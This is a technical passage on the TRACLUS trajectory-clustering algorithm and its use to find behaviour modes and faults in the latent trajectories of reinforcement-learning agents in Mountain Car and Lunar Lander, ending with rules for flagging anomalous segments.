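The angle distance cannot exceed the length of the shorter segment. A very short segment therefore has a small angle distance to every other segment, whatever its direction, and can link segments that belong in separate clusters.

Let $L_1$ run from (0,0) to (10,0), and let $L_3$ run back along the same line from (10,0) to (0,0). The TRACLUS distance between them is 10. A third segment, $L_2$, runs from (0,0) to (0.5,0). Its distance to $L_1$ is 0 and its distance to $L_3$ is 0.5, so with a neighbour radius of 1 it is a neighbour of both. Density-based clustering links chains of neighbours, so this short segment can merge two opposite movements into one cluster.

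Lee and colleagues noticed this effect and suggest lengthening the segments by adding a small constant to the cost of keeping the original steps, so that the scan cuts less often. In their experience, making segments 20–30% longer generally improves the clustering. For anomaly detection, however, a brief odd movement may itself be a short segment, and fewer cuts may smooth it away.

The same three segments show that this distance is not a metric. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third object is never shorter than the direct distance between two objects. Here the direct distance is 10 and the detour through $L_2$ is 0.5, so two segments that are both close to a third can still be far apart. A metric must also give any two different objects a nonzero distance, but the distance between $L_1$ and $L_2$ is zero.

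Later researchers have used distances without this problem. *Stable Trajectory Clustering* (Rahmani, Davoodi and Calabrese, 2025) also clusters line segments by density, but it treats each segment as an object moving at constant speed during a fixed time interval. The distance between two segments is the average gap between their objects over that interval, which satisfies the triangle inequality. Under this distance, $L_1$ and $L_3$ are 5 apart and $L_2$ is about 4.8 from each, so the short segment $L_2$ no longer links them.

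However, this distance compares objects at the same moment. An agent may start its final climb at step 10 in one episode and at step 40 in another, and a tester would want those two stretches in the same cluster. TRACLUS can match them without any alignment because it ignores time. Van der Hoog and colleagues compare pieces of the original trajectories instead of straight segments, using the discrete Fréchet distance. This distance pairs up the points of two pieces in order, so that the largest gap between paired points is as small as possible, and takes that gap as the distance. Their algorithm also ignores when each piece occurs, and it avoids the problems caused by short segments, although the tester still has to set a maximum distance.

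### How a cluster grows

The grouping phase adapts DBSCAN from points to segments. Lee and colleagues write its radius as $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) and its minimum number of neighbours as MinLns. The neighbourhood of a segment $L$ is the set of all segments within that radius:

$$N_\varepsilon(L) = \{L' : \operatorname{dist}(L, L') \le \varepsilon\}.$$

It includes $L$ itself. If it has at least MinLns members, $L$ is a core segment.

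Like DBSCAN, TRACLUS grows a cluster from one core segment to the next. A border segment neighbours a core segment but has too few neighbours to be one itself, so it joins the cluster without extending it. Segments with no core segment among their neighbours remain noise. Because TRACLUS visits segments one at a time, it may first label a segment as noise and later add it to a cluster that reaches it.

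A border segment can be within reach of two clusters. Schubert, Sander and colleagues (2017) explain in *DBSCAN Revisited, Revisited* that DBSCAN puts such a point in only one of them, and that the choice can depend on the order of the data. They consider this rare and of little interest, but it may matter more when studying an agent, because a segment between two behaviour modes could be where the policy switches from one to the other. Shuffling the segments and clustering them again is an easy way to find such cases.

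TRACLUS then applies a filter that DBSCAN does not have. It counts the different trajectories that contributed segments to each cluster and deletes the cluster if the count is below a threshold, which is MinLns by default. Suppose MinLns is 3 and three segments, all neighbours of one another, form a cluster. If two of them come from the same trajectory, the cluster represents only two trajectories and TRACLUS deletes it. Lee and colleagues added this rule because a dense bundle of segments from a single trajectory does not show what different trajectories have in common.

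The filter can delete a cluster that contains anomalous behaviour. For example, an agent that gets stuck and circles for a whole episode produces many nearly identical segments. These easily form a dense cluster, but the filter deletes it because all the segments come from one trajectory. The published procedure does not relabel the deleted segments as noise, so they may appear neither among the clusters nor in the noise. A tester should keep the deleted clusters and inspect them separately.

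### The cost of finding neighbours

TRACLUS searches for the neighbours of each segment once. Without a spatial index, a data structure that finds nearby objects without checking every one, each search goes through all $n$ segments, so the time grows as $n^2$. A thousand segments make 499,500 pairs, which a modern computer handles easily, but a million make about 500 billion. Lee and colleagues state that a spatial index would reduce the time to the order of $n\log n$.

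One problem with the faster figure is that common spatial indexes rely on the triangle inequality, which the TRACLUS distance does not obey, so they do not work directly with it. Lee and colleagues mention a technique for converting the distance into one that does obey the inequality, but leave it for future work.

The other problem is DBSCAN's running time. It is often given as $n\log n$, but Gan and Tao (2015), in *DBSCAN Revisited*, point out that the original algorithm takes time of order $n^2$ in the worst case. If all the points lie within the radius of one another, just listing each point's neighbours takes that long. They also prove that in three or more dimensions any exact algorithm needs time of order at least $n^{4/3}$, unless some well-studied problems in geometry have surprisingly fast solutions. Their proof concerns points and ordinary Euclidean distance, so it doesn't apply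 directly to TRACLUS, but it removes the basis for expecting $n\log n$ in a latent space.

Schubert and colleagues accept that the faster running time is not theoretically guaranteed, but they dispute the conclusion that DBSCAN is impractical, because indexes speed it up substantially in many applications and even the quadratic-time version can be useful. For experiments the size of the Mountain Car study, comparing every pair is simplest and needs no index.

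### Choosing epsilon and MinLns

To choose $\varepsilon$, Lee and colleagues look at how unevenly the neighbours are distributed. If $\varepsilon$ is very small, every segment has only itself as a neighbour. If it is very large, every segment has all $n$. Both extremes give equal counts and no useful clusters. In between, segments in dense regions have more neighbours than isolated ones. Lee and colleagues measure this unevenness by the entropy of the counts,

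$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|N_\varepsilon(L_i)|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}|N_\varepsilon(L_j)|},$$

and choose the $\varepsilon$ for which it is lowest. Entropy reaches its maximum of $\log_2 n$ when all the counts are equal.

With four segments, three of them close together and the fourth far away, the neighbour counts at a suitable radius are 3, 3, 3 and 1. Dividing by the total of 10 gives shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and

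$$H = 3 \times 0.3\log_2\frac{1}{0.3} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 1.90 \text{ bits}.$$

Equal counts would give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Counts are equal when the radius is so small that all four segments are alone or so large that all four are neighbours, so the rule selects this radius over either extreme.

But low entropy indicates uneven density, and good clusters can be equally dense. For example, six segments might form two tight groups of three. At the radius that separates the groups perfectly, every segment has three neighbours, counting itself, and the entropy is $\log_2 6$, the same as if every segment were alone. Choosing the radius with the lowest entropy could therefore miss the best setting. This rule works better when the data contain noise or clusters of different densities, as real trajectories usually do.

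Lee and colleagues set MinLns to the average neighbour count at the chosen $\varepsilon$ plus 1 to 3. In the four-segment example the average is 2.5, so MinLns should be between 3.5 and 5.5. No segment has that many neighbours, so all four become noise. Remman and Lekkas instead round the average up, here to 3, which lets the three close segments form a cluster. Four segments are too few to judge either rule, but in general rounding up gives a lower MinLns, and so more core segments and less noise. This makes the noise label somewhat more selective, but also lets a few similar unusual segments form a cluster more easily.

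Lee and colleagues write that the values these two rules give are not obviously optimal. They treat each value as the centre of a range in which an expert should try several settings and look at the results.

TRACLUS also uses a single $\varepsilon$ for the whole data set. *Understanding Trajectory Behavior* (2015), which compares TRACLUS with another method, notes that TRACLUS cannot extract dense and sparse clusters at the same time. Suppose two common behaviour modes lie 3 units apart, while the segments of a rare but consistent mode lie 4 units from one another. An $\varepsilon$ large enough to connect the rare mode's segments would also merge the two common modes. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough to keep the common modes apart, TRACLUS labels the rare mode as noise. The noise can therefore contain whole behaviour modes that the agent uses only occasionally. Clustering the noise segments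 again with a larger $\varepsilon$ could recover these modes.

### Hurricanes, elk and deer

Lee and colleagues tested TRACLUS on 570 Atlantic hurricane tracks from 1950 to 2004, with 17,736 positions in latitude and longitude. The entropy was lowest at $\varepsilon = 31$, where a segment had 4.39 neighbours on average. They tried values of $\varepsilon$ near 31 with MinLns from 5 to 7, inspected the results on a map and chose $\varepsilon = 30$ and MinLns = 6.

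These settings produced seven clusters, including a lower horizontal one for east-to-west movement, an upper horizontal one for west-to-east movement, and vertical ones for south-to-north movement. These agree with the known paths of Atlantic hurricanes, some of which travel west, turn north and then head back east. Because TRACLUS clusters segments, it could group the westward part of a curved track with hurricanes that never turned.

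The result was quite sensitive to $\varepsilon$. There were seven clusters at $\varepsilon = 30$, but nine at 25, with an average of 38 segments each, and three at 35, with an average of 174.

Many of the hurricane segments belonged to no cluster. The entropies that Lee and colleagues plot for the hurricanes are all above 10 bits, and the entropy of $n$ segments cannot exceed $\log_2 n$, so there must have been more than 1,024 segments. The clusters held about 342 of them at $\varepsilon = 25$ (at most about a third) and about 522 at $\varepsilon = 35$ (at most about half). Treating every segment outside the clusters as an anomaly would have made the term nearly meaningless. Remman and Lekkas also found that TRACLUS labelled many latent segments as noise, and they assigned these segments to clusters afterwards.

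The animal data came from radio tracking in a research forest. The elk data had 33 trajectories with 47,204 positions. The entropy was lowest at $\varepsilon = 25$, and Lee and colleagues chose 27 and a MinLns of 9 by eye. TRACLUS found 13 clusters, but none in one region that looked dense on the map. The elk there had taken different paths, which suggests that TRACLUS responds to similar movement and not just to crowded space. This is encouraging for its use on agents. For 32 deer, with $\varepsilon = 29$ and MinLns = 8, TRACLUS found two clusters, in the two densest regions.

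In both tests the researchers judged the clusters mainly by looking at them, and they had chosen the final settings in the same way. They also computed a quality score, which adds up the squared distances between segments within each cluster and, as a penalty, those between the noise segments:

$$Q = \sum_{i}\frac{1}{2|C_i|}\sum_{x,y\in C_i}\operatorname{dist}(x,y)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{2|N|}\sum_{w,z\in N}\operatorname{dist}(w,z)^2.$$

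Here $C_i$ is a cluster and $N$ is the set of noise segments. A lower score is better. For the hurricanes, the score was better with a MinLns of 5, but the researchers preferred the map they got with 6. They offer the score only as a hint of quality, and *Understanding Trajectory Behavior* adds that it does not transfer easily to methods other than variants of TRACLUS.

The tests give reasonable evidence that TRACLUS finds common stretches of trajectories that a person would recognise. Nobody checked whether the noise segments came from unusual hurricanes or animals, so there is very little evidence about anomalies. Lee and colleagues wanted to filter out the noise, but someone testing agents may want to study it.

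### From two dimensions to many

Most of the algorithm works in a latent space without changes. Lee and colleagues define trajectories for any number of dimensions, and the segment distance uses only lengths, projections and angles, which can be calculated from vector products in 13 or 64 dimensions as easily as in two. The steps for cutting trajectories, growing clusters and filtering them need no other geometric quantities, and neither does the entropy rule.

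The exception is the final step, which summarises each cluster by a representative trajectory. TRACLUS rotates the axes to match the cluster's average direction, sweeps a line across the segments and averages their positions wherever the line crosses at least MinLns of them. Lee and colleagues describe this in two dimensions and note that it also works in three. Testing agents doesn't require this step. Remman and Lekkas instead traced the clustered segments back to positions and velocities and examined those.

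Both tests used two coordinates, so they do not show that equal weights, making segments 20–30% longer, or the rules for $\varepsilon$ and MinLns work well in 13 dimensions. In two dimensions, a line has one perpendicular direction and one parallel direction, but in 13 dimensions it has 12 perpendicular directions and still only one parallel direction. If differences are spread evenly over the dimensions, the perpendicular distance will therefore tend to dominate, and the positions of two segments along a shared course will matter less.

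The angle distance also changes with dimension. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, the typical (root-mean-square) value of $\sin\theta$ is $\sqrt{1 - 1/d}$, which is 0.71 in two dimensions, 0.96 in 13 and 0.99 in 64. Nearly all unrelated segments are therefore almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so the angle distance is close to the full length of the shorter segment and no longer distinguishes moderately different directions from very different ones. The real effect is probably smaller, because latent trajectories do not move in random directions, and in Mountain Car they stay on a two-dimensional surface. One could measure the three distance components on the recorded segments and adjust the weights if one component is much larger than the others.

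The shape of the movement may be a more serious difference than the number of dimensions. Lee and colleagues say that TRACLUS mainly supports straight motion and list circular motion as a future extension. *Vector Field k-Means* (2012) describes artificial data with two centres of motion that TRACLUS could not separate. In one case each trajectory was a single segment, so the cutting did not cause the failure. Both groups contained segments close to the same segment, and the distance alone could not keep them apart. Mountain Car trajectories loop as the car rocks, at least in position and velocity, and many control tasks involve similar cycles.

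Lee and colleagues also left the use of timing to future work. TRACLUS uses the positions of a segment's endpoints but not the number of steps between them, so an agent that takes 20 steps between two points can produce the same segment as one that takes five. In Mountain Car, two runs along the same path in position and velocity take almost the same time, because velocity determines how far the car moves at each step. For an agent whose observations do not include its speed, a tester could record the number of steps in each segment and look for unusually slow members of each cluster.

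## What clustering showed in Mountain Car and Lunar Lander

Two small studies from 2024 examined whether regions of latent space match behaviour modes. In February, Remman and Lekkas clustered the latent trajectories of one Mountain Car policy with TRACLUS. In June, Remman and colleagues used maps of latent space to steer a simulated lunar lander from one kind of behaviour to another. Both studies went beyond interpreting plots by changing some of the agent's actions and rerunning the episode.

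### One policy and 100 starting states

Remman and Lekkas used the continuous version of Mountain Car, where an action $a$ is any push from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right) and the flag stands at 0.45. The usual reward charges the agent for effort, $0.1a^2$ per step according to Gymnasium, and adds 100 on arrival. They replaced the charge for effort with a flat cost per step:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 100 & \text{if } x_t \ge 0.45\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

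An episode of $N$ steps therefore has a return of $100 - (N-1) = 101 - N$, so each extra step lowers the return by one point. The change also makes speed the only criterion for judging whether behaviour is faulty. Under the original reward, a slow climb with gentle pushes might have been better than a faster one.

The researchers trained the policy for 100,000 time steps, saving a copy every 1,000. They then ran the best-performing copy from a grid of 100 starting states until the car reached the flag. Since all the runs they plotted ended at the flag, clustering could at most show where the car took longer than necessary to get there.

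The grid's positions run from −1.25 to 0.5, but the environment stops the car at −1.2, and 0.5 is already past the flag. A few of the 100 starting states may therefore be impossible during an episode.

PaCMAP then reduced the 64 recorded activations to 13 dimensions, the number set by the 99.9% variance rule, and TRACLUS clustered the resulting trajectories.

### Putting the noise segments into clusters

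TRACLUS left many segments out of every cluster. Remman and Lekkas wanted a complete map of the policy's behaviour, so they added a procedure that TRACLUS does not have:

1. Take a segment that TRACLUS labelled as noise.
2. For each cluster, find the $n$ segments nearest to the noise segment and average their distances from it.
3. Put the noise segment in the cluster with the smallest average.
4. Do the same for the other noise segments, then repeat the whole pass with the enlarged clusters until nothing changes. Only segments that began as noise can move.

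The paper does not give the value of $n$. For example, $n$ might be 2 and the two clusters might contain the numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, 5.1, 5.2. A noise point at 3.5 is on average 2.35 from its two nearest points in the lower cluster and 1.55 from its two nearest in the upper one, so it joins the upper cluster. A point at 50 would also join the upper cluster, because the procedure has no maximum distance.

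Reassigning one noise point can also change which cluster another joins. A noise point at 3.0 would initially join the lower cluster, because its average distance to that cluster is 1.85, compared with 2.05 to the upper one. Once the point at 3.5 has joined the upper cluster, the average distance from 3.0 to that cluster falls to 1.25, so 3.0 joins it too, and the upper cluster then extends across most of the gap.

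Reassigning noise segments to clusters discards information that is useful for anomaly detection. Afterwards, even the most isolated segment has the same label as those in the middle of its cluster. Saving the original noise labels first would preserve this information for anyone repeating the method to look for anomalies. Remman and Lekkas instead looked for episodes that shared a cluster and later diverged, and complete clusters are convenient for that purpose. They list a better reassignment procedure as future work.

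### 17 clusters or 42

Remman and Lekkas also ran TRACLUS on the full 64-dimensional latent space to see what PaCMAP contributed. This produced 17 clusters, compared with 42 in the reduced space. They traced both sets of clusters back to positions and velocities, gave each cluster a colour, and compared the plots by eye.

The 17 clusters had clear boundaries but seemed to mix different kinds of behaviour. One cluster, which began near position 0 with the car moving left at top speed, contained at least three kinds: pushing right while moving right, pushing left while moving right, and pushing left while moving left. The 42 clusters divided the state space more finely and shared many of the boundaries between the 17.

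Some of the 42 clusters also looked mixed, including a large one in the middle of the plot. The researchers attributed mixed behaviour in the reduced space to the policy behaving poorly in that region, although they had treated it as a weakness of the clustering in the full latent space. Either explanation could be right in either case, and the plots don't show which. Smaller clusters also tend to look purer however they are produced, so a fair comparison would need either two clusterings with similar numbers of clusters or a score for how varied the actions within each cluster are, and the study has neither.

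### Four episodes near the energy boundary

The most interesting part of the state space is where the car has barely enough energy, or not quite enough, to climb straight to the flag. A small difference in the agent's response there can decide whether the car needs another run-up. Remman and Lekkas picked four episodes that start in this area and called them T1 to T4.

T2 and T4 start in the same cluster, where the car pushes right. The researchers interpreted this as the behaviour mode for a direct climb. T4 then moves to another cluster, where the car pushes left, slows down and rolls back. If the policy was attempting a direct climb in T4, it abandoned the attempt.

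T1 and T3 share a different cluster, in which the push changes direction. T1 then goes straight up to the flag, while T3 first climbs the left slope to gather energy. The researchers suspected that the policy also responded wrongly in this region, at least for T1, where the change seemed to delay a climb the car could have started at once.

In both pairs, the clustering matched episodes that began with a similar response but continued differently. It did not show which episode was at fault or what the car should have done instead. The researchers had to use the physics of the task to choose, and they suspected the episode that turned back in the first pair and the one that went straight to the flag in the second.

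When trajectories share a cluster but continue differently, the fault may lie in the clustering rather than the policy. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026) attributes a similar problem in simulated walking robots to the clustering. Clustering time steps by the robot's state alone could group those with similar postures but different continuations. Adding the action, the next state and the next action to the data made the transitions between clusters more regular on all three robots. By that reasoning, T2 and T4 might belong in separate clusters.

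The physics offers another innocent explanation. Two cars can respond identically from nearly identical states, and one will clear the hill while the other stalls. The location of this boundary follows from the equations of motion that Gymnasium publishes. Under a constant full push to the right, the velocity changes at each step by $0.0015 - 0.0025\cos(3x)$. If one treats time as continuous, the quantity

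$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + \tfrac{0.0025}{3}\sin(3x) - 0.0015x$$

stays constant during the climb. Gravity is stronger than the engine until the car passes $x \approx 0.31$, where $\cos(3x) = 0.6$. A car with zero velocity at that point has $E \approx 0.000203$, so a car that starts further left needs at least this much to get past it.

At position −0.35, this requires a velocity of about 0.0283, or 0.0282 if one steps through the environment's discrete equations. Remman and Lekkas chose a start at position −0.35 with velocity 0.028 to test T4's region. If the printed velocity is exact, this is slightly too slow, and the car would stall near position 0.27 and roll back even with the engine at full power to the right from the first step. But the shortfall is smaller than the rounding in the printed velocity, so the safest conclusion is that this start lies almost exactly on the boundary.

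For T1's region, the car starts at rest at position −0.7. There $E \approx 0.000331$, well above the requirement, so the car can climb directly. A car at rest could start as far right as about −0.65 and still do so.

These calculations support the researchers' suspicions. A policy that pushes right near T4's start is attempting a climb that will fail or barely succeed, while any action other than pushing right near T1's start wastes time.

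### Testing the two suspected errors

To test the first suspicion, Remman and Lekkas started the car at −0.35 with velocity 0.028, forced a full push to the left as the first action, and let the policy choose the rest. The return rose from 17 to 22 because the car reached the goal after 79 steps instead of 84. Pushing fully left instead of right for one step changes the velocity by at most 0.003, about a tenth of the car's starting speed. The change presumably helped because the car stopped climbing sooner and so began its run-up earlier.

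For the second correction, they started the car at rest at position −0.7 and forced the first three actions to be full pushes to the right. The return rose from 37 to 41, meaning the episode took 60 steps instead of 64. Each correction shortened the episode by about 6%.

The paired runs differed only in the forced actions, so those actions must have caused the improvement. In these two cases, the policy's own choice was therefore not the best one. The study proposed hand-written corrections for whole regions of the state space, but it reports the result for only one start in each region, so it is unknown how far either fault extends. Neither start could occur in the standard environment, where each episode begins with the car at rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4. The car could pass through similar states as it rocks during an ordinary episode, but the study does not report how often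 this happened with this policy.

Two successes out of two are also weak evidence of how well clustering finds faults. Better actions may have been available from many other starts, including ones in clusters that looked consistent. A useful control would have been to force a few actions from randomly chosen starts and count how often the return rose.

Remman and Lekkas concede that in an environment as simple as Mountain Car, domain knowledge alone could have revealed the same faults. A short calculation confirms this for the start at −0.7. Under the equations of motion, a constant full push to the right brings the car to the flag in about 53 steps, 11 fewer than the policy needed and 7 fewer than the corrected run. Without using activations or clusters, the calculation shows a larger fault than the study reported, because the policy must still have been losing time after the three forced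 actions.

The paper presents its method as a convenient supplement to domain knowledge, and the evidence fits that modest claim. The clusters summarised the policy compactly and drew attention to a few episodes worth testing. The study does not show whether the method would help where nobody can work out the right action by hand, which is where a tester would need it most.

### Steering a lunar lander through latent space

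The later study used a harder task, Lunar Lander, in which the agent must use a main engine and side thrusters to land a spacecraft gently on a pad. The agent gets more points for being close to the pad, slow and upright, and loses points each time it fires an engine. Landing safely adds 100 points and crashing subtracts 100. An episode counts as solved at 200 points or more.

Remman and colleagues trained several policies and tested each over 1,000 episodes. They selected policies with a high average return and a low minimum because they wanted policies that usually worked but sometimes failed. Policy A had two hidden layers of 64 units and averaged 134.9 points, which is below the score at which the task counts as solved. Policy B had two hidden layers of 128 units and averaged 206 points.

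The researchers identified failed episodes by their outcomes, a crash or a failure to land in time, and plotted latent trajectories on two-dimensional PaCMAP maps. For each failed episode, they looked for a successful one that started close to it on the map. They judged by eye which regions corresponded to which behaviour, and did not use TRACLUS or any other clustering algorithm. The study therefore provides evidence about whether latent regions matter for behaviour, but none about detecting failures from latent trajectories, because the researchers already knew which episodes had failed.

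In Policy A's failed episode, the main engine never fired and the lander fell to the ground. The researchers suggest that no similar situation had come up in training. A successful episode began very close to it in latent space, and the two starts were hard to tell apart on the map. The main difference was that the lander was more nearly upright in the successful episode. The successful trajectory jumped to the opposite corner of the map when the main engine began to fire, a jump that the failed trajectory never made.

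Policy B failed by hovering. Its latent trajectory cycled through four separate regions of the map while the lander stayed in the air. Current versions of the environment end an episode after 1,000 steps, according to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* documentation, so a policy that keeps hovering will run out of time.

A detector that looks only for isolated points would have trouble with both failures. A hovering lander keeps returning to the same four regions, which makes them dense. The fatal fall begins in the same part of latent space as successful episodes, so the two are hard to tell apart at that stage.

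To move the lander from one behaviour mode to another, Remman and colleagues treated the change as a planning problem. They picked a latent vector $z^*$ from the part of the successful episode where the desired behaviour occurred, and searched for a sequence of engine commands $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$ that would bring the lander's own latent vector as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \;\|z^* - f(x_T)\| \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad x_{t+1} = g(x_t, u_t).$$

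Here $x_t$ is the lander's physical state, $f$ is, as before, all of the policy's layers except the last, and $g$ is a hand-written model of the lander's motion. The search also had to stay within the engines' limits. The ideal target was a whole region of latent space, but the researchers found such regions hard to define, so they used a single point they believed was inside one.

They made the environment easier to predict by removing the random variation in the main engine and the random push at the start of each episode. They also let the side thrusters fire below half power, which the original environment does not allow. Even with these changes, the solver failed when it used exact second derivatives of the objective. With approximate ones, it found local minima, which may not be the best plans.

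For each policy, the researchers steered a failed episode towards the successful region, then did the reverse.

| Policy | Original episode | Steered towards | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fell and crashed | Firing the main engine and landing | −115 | +241 |
| B | Hovered | Landing | −58 | +228 |
| A | Landed | Falling | +245 | −116 |
| B | Landed | Hovering | +233 | −79 |

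These changes are much larger than those in Mountain Car, partly because of the bonus for landing and the penalty for crashing. When Policy A landed instead of crashing, the bonus and the avoided penalty made up 200 of the 356 points it gained.

In the first case, the plan fired the main engine to slow the fall and used the side thrusters at full power to bring the lander upright. Remman and colleagues took this as support for their idea that the lander's angle had determined which behaviour mode the policy entered. They also plotted the distance to the target in the full latent space, and the steered lander came much closer than it had at any point in the failed episode. Distortion in the PaCMAP map does not affect that result, but it might affect the number of regions and the sudden jump between corners, since PaCMAP can break a continuous path into pieces.

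### Did changing the latent vector matter?

All four attempts worked in both directions, which is encouraging. But a network without memory computes its latent vector from the current state, so a plan can reach the target vector only by changing the lander's state, including its speed, height and angle. The first rescued lander ended up slower and more upright, and a policy that averages 134.9 points may well be able to land from there, whatever role its latent regions play.

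The reverse experiments have the same problem. A plan that steers towards the latent vector of a falling lander will tend to produce a falling lander, which no policy may then be able to save. Policy B's reverse case is more informative because a hovering lander is still physically recoverable. Something about the states the lander had entered led the policy to keep hovering, and the latent target had correctly located those states.

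One way to separate the two explanations would be to give the planner the successful episode's physical state as its target instead of the latent vector. If the lander landed equally often, the latent space would have contributed only a way to choose the target. Another would be to find two physical states that are about equally easy to land from but lie in different latent regions, and see whether the policy behaves differently. Remman and colleagues report neither test. Their four interventions show that better or worse action sequences existed in the chosen episodes, and that latent vectors from other episodes could serve as targets for finding them. The interventions also needed an analytical model of the environment, which is rarely available for more complex tasks, so the researchers suggest learning an approximate model instead.

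### Work since 2024

There seems to be no published replication of either study, and no later work that applies TRACLUS to another agent's latent space. The first author, Sindre Benjamin Remman, has a staff page at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that lists the lunar lander study as a chapter in a collected volume but omits the Mountain Car study. None of the later titles there mentions clustering.

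His research has since turned to counterfactual explanations, which look for a changed input that would have led a model to a different output. Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, applied the idea to a small wheeled robot that senses its surroundings with a laser scanner. A user specifies a control output, and a genetic algorithm arranges circles and rectangles around the robot until the simulated scan would make the policy produce that output. The method leaves the policy unchanged and alters what the robot observes, whereas the Mountain Car test kept the state and changed the action. It can help to explain an action that already looks suspicious, but it does not search a set of trajectories for suspicious ones.

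The nearest later work on Mountain Car comes from He and colleagues, who clustered the episodes that began from their fault-triggering starts. They compared sequences of states, not activations, using dynamic time warping, a distance that stretches or compresses two sequences in time to find their closest match. They then repeatedly merged the closest clusters, stopping at a chosen distance threshold. Their work does not test the latent-space approach, but it does indicate that interpretation takes more work as tasks become more complex. In Walker2D, where the agent controls a two-legged walking robot, they still had hundreds of distinct patterns at the loosest of their three distance thresholds. Remman and Lekkas interpreted a handful of clusters by looking at coloured lines on a plot of position against velocity. A tester with hundreds of clusters and no two-dimensional state space to plot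 them in would need a rule for choosing which to examine.

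## Rules that separate anomalous segments from normal ones

TRACLUS sorts segments into clusters and noise, but a tester still needs a rule for choosing which to examine. At least four such rules follow fairly directly from a clustering, and they detect different kinds of anomaly. Another algorithm, TRAOD, searches for outlying segments without clustering them first.

### Segments that fit no cluster

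The simplest rule flags every segment that TRACLUS labels as noise. This can find states the agent seldom reaches and rare responses to common states. It misses anomalies that happen often enough to form a cluster, like the emulator bug in Breakout.

The rule also tends to flag too many segments. At two of the settings Lee and colleagues tried on hurricanes, at least half of the segments belonged to no cluster. Some noise may also consist of small but coherent groups. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) clusters student records with UMAP and DBSCAN, which labelled about a quarter of the cohort as noise. Clustering that quarter again revealed at least two well-separated groups, which means that many of these students were unusual in similar ways.

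*STCAD* (2026) gives some evidence that the noise label is meaningful, at least for ships. An encoder that compressed and reconstructed ship trajectories made larger errors on those labelled as noise. This evidence is weak because the encoder had learned mainly from common trajectories, so its errors, like the noise label, reflect rarity. The ships' types are more informative. Trajectories labelled as noise were twice as likely as clustered ones to belong to a ship outside the five main types, which include cargo and fishing vessels.

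Remman and Lekkas reassigned every noise segment to a cluster, which leaves no segments for this rule to flag. Reassignment can also cause errors in the other rules. Suppose an episode passes from cluster A to cluster B with one noise segment between them, and the nearest cluster to that segment is C. After reassignment, the episode appears to go from A to C to B. If no other episode does this, a rule that looks for rare transitions would flag A to C and C to B, although neither transition happened.

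Besides saving the original noise labels, a tester can record each segment's distance to its assigned cluster, or reassign only the noise segments within a maximum distance of a cluster.

### Dense clusters from very few episodes

The noise rule alone can miss anomalies such as the hovering lunar lander. Suppose a tester records 100 episodes, and in one of them the lander hovers for 1,000 steps, repeating the same 50-step loop 20 times. Each segment of the loop then has 19 near-copies from the other laps. If MinLns is 8, all these segments are core segments and form one or more dense clusters, so the noise rule flags none of them.

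However, only one episode contributed to these clusters, so the TRACLUS filter deletes them, which removes the failure from the results. The tester should instead flag every cluster whose segments come from fewer than, say, three episodes.

Xue and colleagues use a similar rule for vehicle routes. They cluster each new piece of a route with past pieces that have the same origin and destination, using DBSCAN, and call the new piece anomalous if it lands in a relatively small cluster. They prefer this to scoring density because it avoids an explicit threshold, although someone still has to decide what counts as relatively small. Cluster size would not identify the hovering lander as anomalous, because its cluster has hundreds of segments, but the number of episodes those segments come from does.

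This rule misses failures that recur. If the lander hovered in 20 of the 100 episodes, the hovering cluster would have 20 sources and look like an ordinary behaviour mode. The rule also produces false alarms when starting states are widely spread, as on the Mountain Car grid, because an episode that starts in a far corner may have no similar episodes to share a cluster with.

### Cluster-mates that end differently

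Remman and Lekkas found suspicious episodes by looking for pairs, such as T1 and T3, that shared a cluster and then took different routes to the flag. One could automate this by recording what followed each segment and comparing it with what followed the nearest segments from other episodes. The record could include the next action, the next cluster or the number of steps left in the episode. If nine neighbouring segments reached the flag in another 58 to 64 steps and a tenth took 84, the tenth would be worth inspecting.

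For policies with continuous actions, this comparison usually works better with outcomes than with single actions, because close neighbours in the original latent space get similar actions even when their episodes end very differently.

Of the four rules, only this one can use how well an episode went. It still misses any fault shared by all members of a cluster, and it flags episodes on either side of a natural boundary, such as the energy boundary in Mountain Car.

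Density rules can also detect poor responses if the features describe the response. *OIL-AD* represents each decision sequence by how close to optimal its actions are and how well successive decisions fit together. One detector it tested was the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. On Lunar Lander sequences with what the study calls policy anomalies, this detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed anomalies and false alarms, was 90.6% with these features and 22.2% without them.

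### Rare transitions between clusters

An episode can pass only through well-populated clusters and still be odd because of the order in which it visits them. To find such cases, one writes each episode as a sequence of clusters and counts how often it moves from one to the next. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$, the estimated probability of that move is

$$\hat P_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}.$$

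Suppose the agent leaves cluster A 200 times, going 150 times to B, 48 times to C and twice to D. The move to D has a probability of 1%, so the rule flags it. The rule works only for clusters that the agent leaves often. If the agent had left A only three times, every observed move would have a probability of at least 33%, and the rule could not flag any of them.

Zahavy and colleagues built a model of this kind for their Atari agents. They treated each move between clusters as a skill and recorded its average length in steps. They used the model to describe policies, so using it to flag anomalies is an inference. They point out that even a nearly deterministic agent in a deterministic game will not always move between clusters in the same way, partly because small variations accumulate along the path and partly because of the clustering itself. A single state near a border can be assigned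 to the neighbouring cluster, which produces two meaningless transitions. To reduce such transitions, they modified k-means so that each state's cluster also depends on the states just before and after it.

The hovering lander is a problem here too. Over 20 laps it repeats the same moves between clusters 20 times, which makes them look common. Counting each move at most once per episode solves this. But counting moves still misses loops that use only common moves and agents that stay in one cluster for too long, since those agents make no moves. The average duration of each skill helps detect these long stays.

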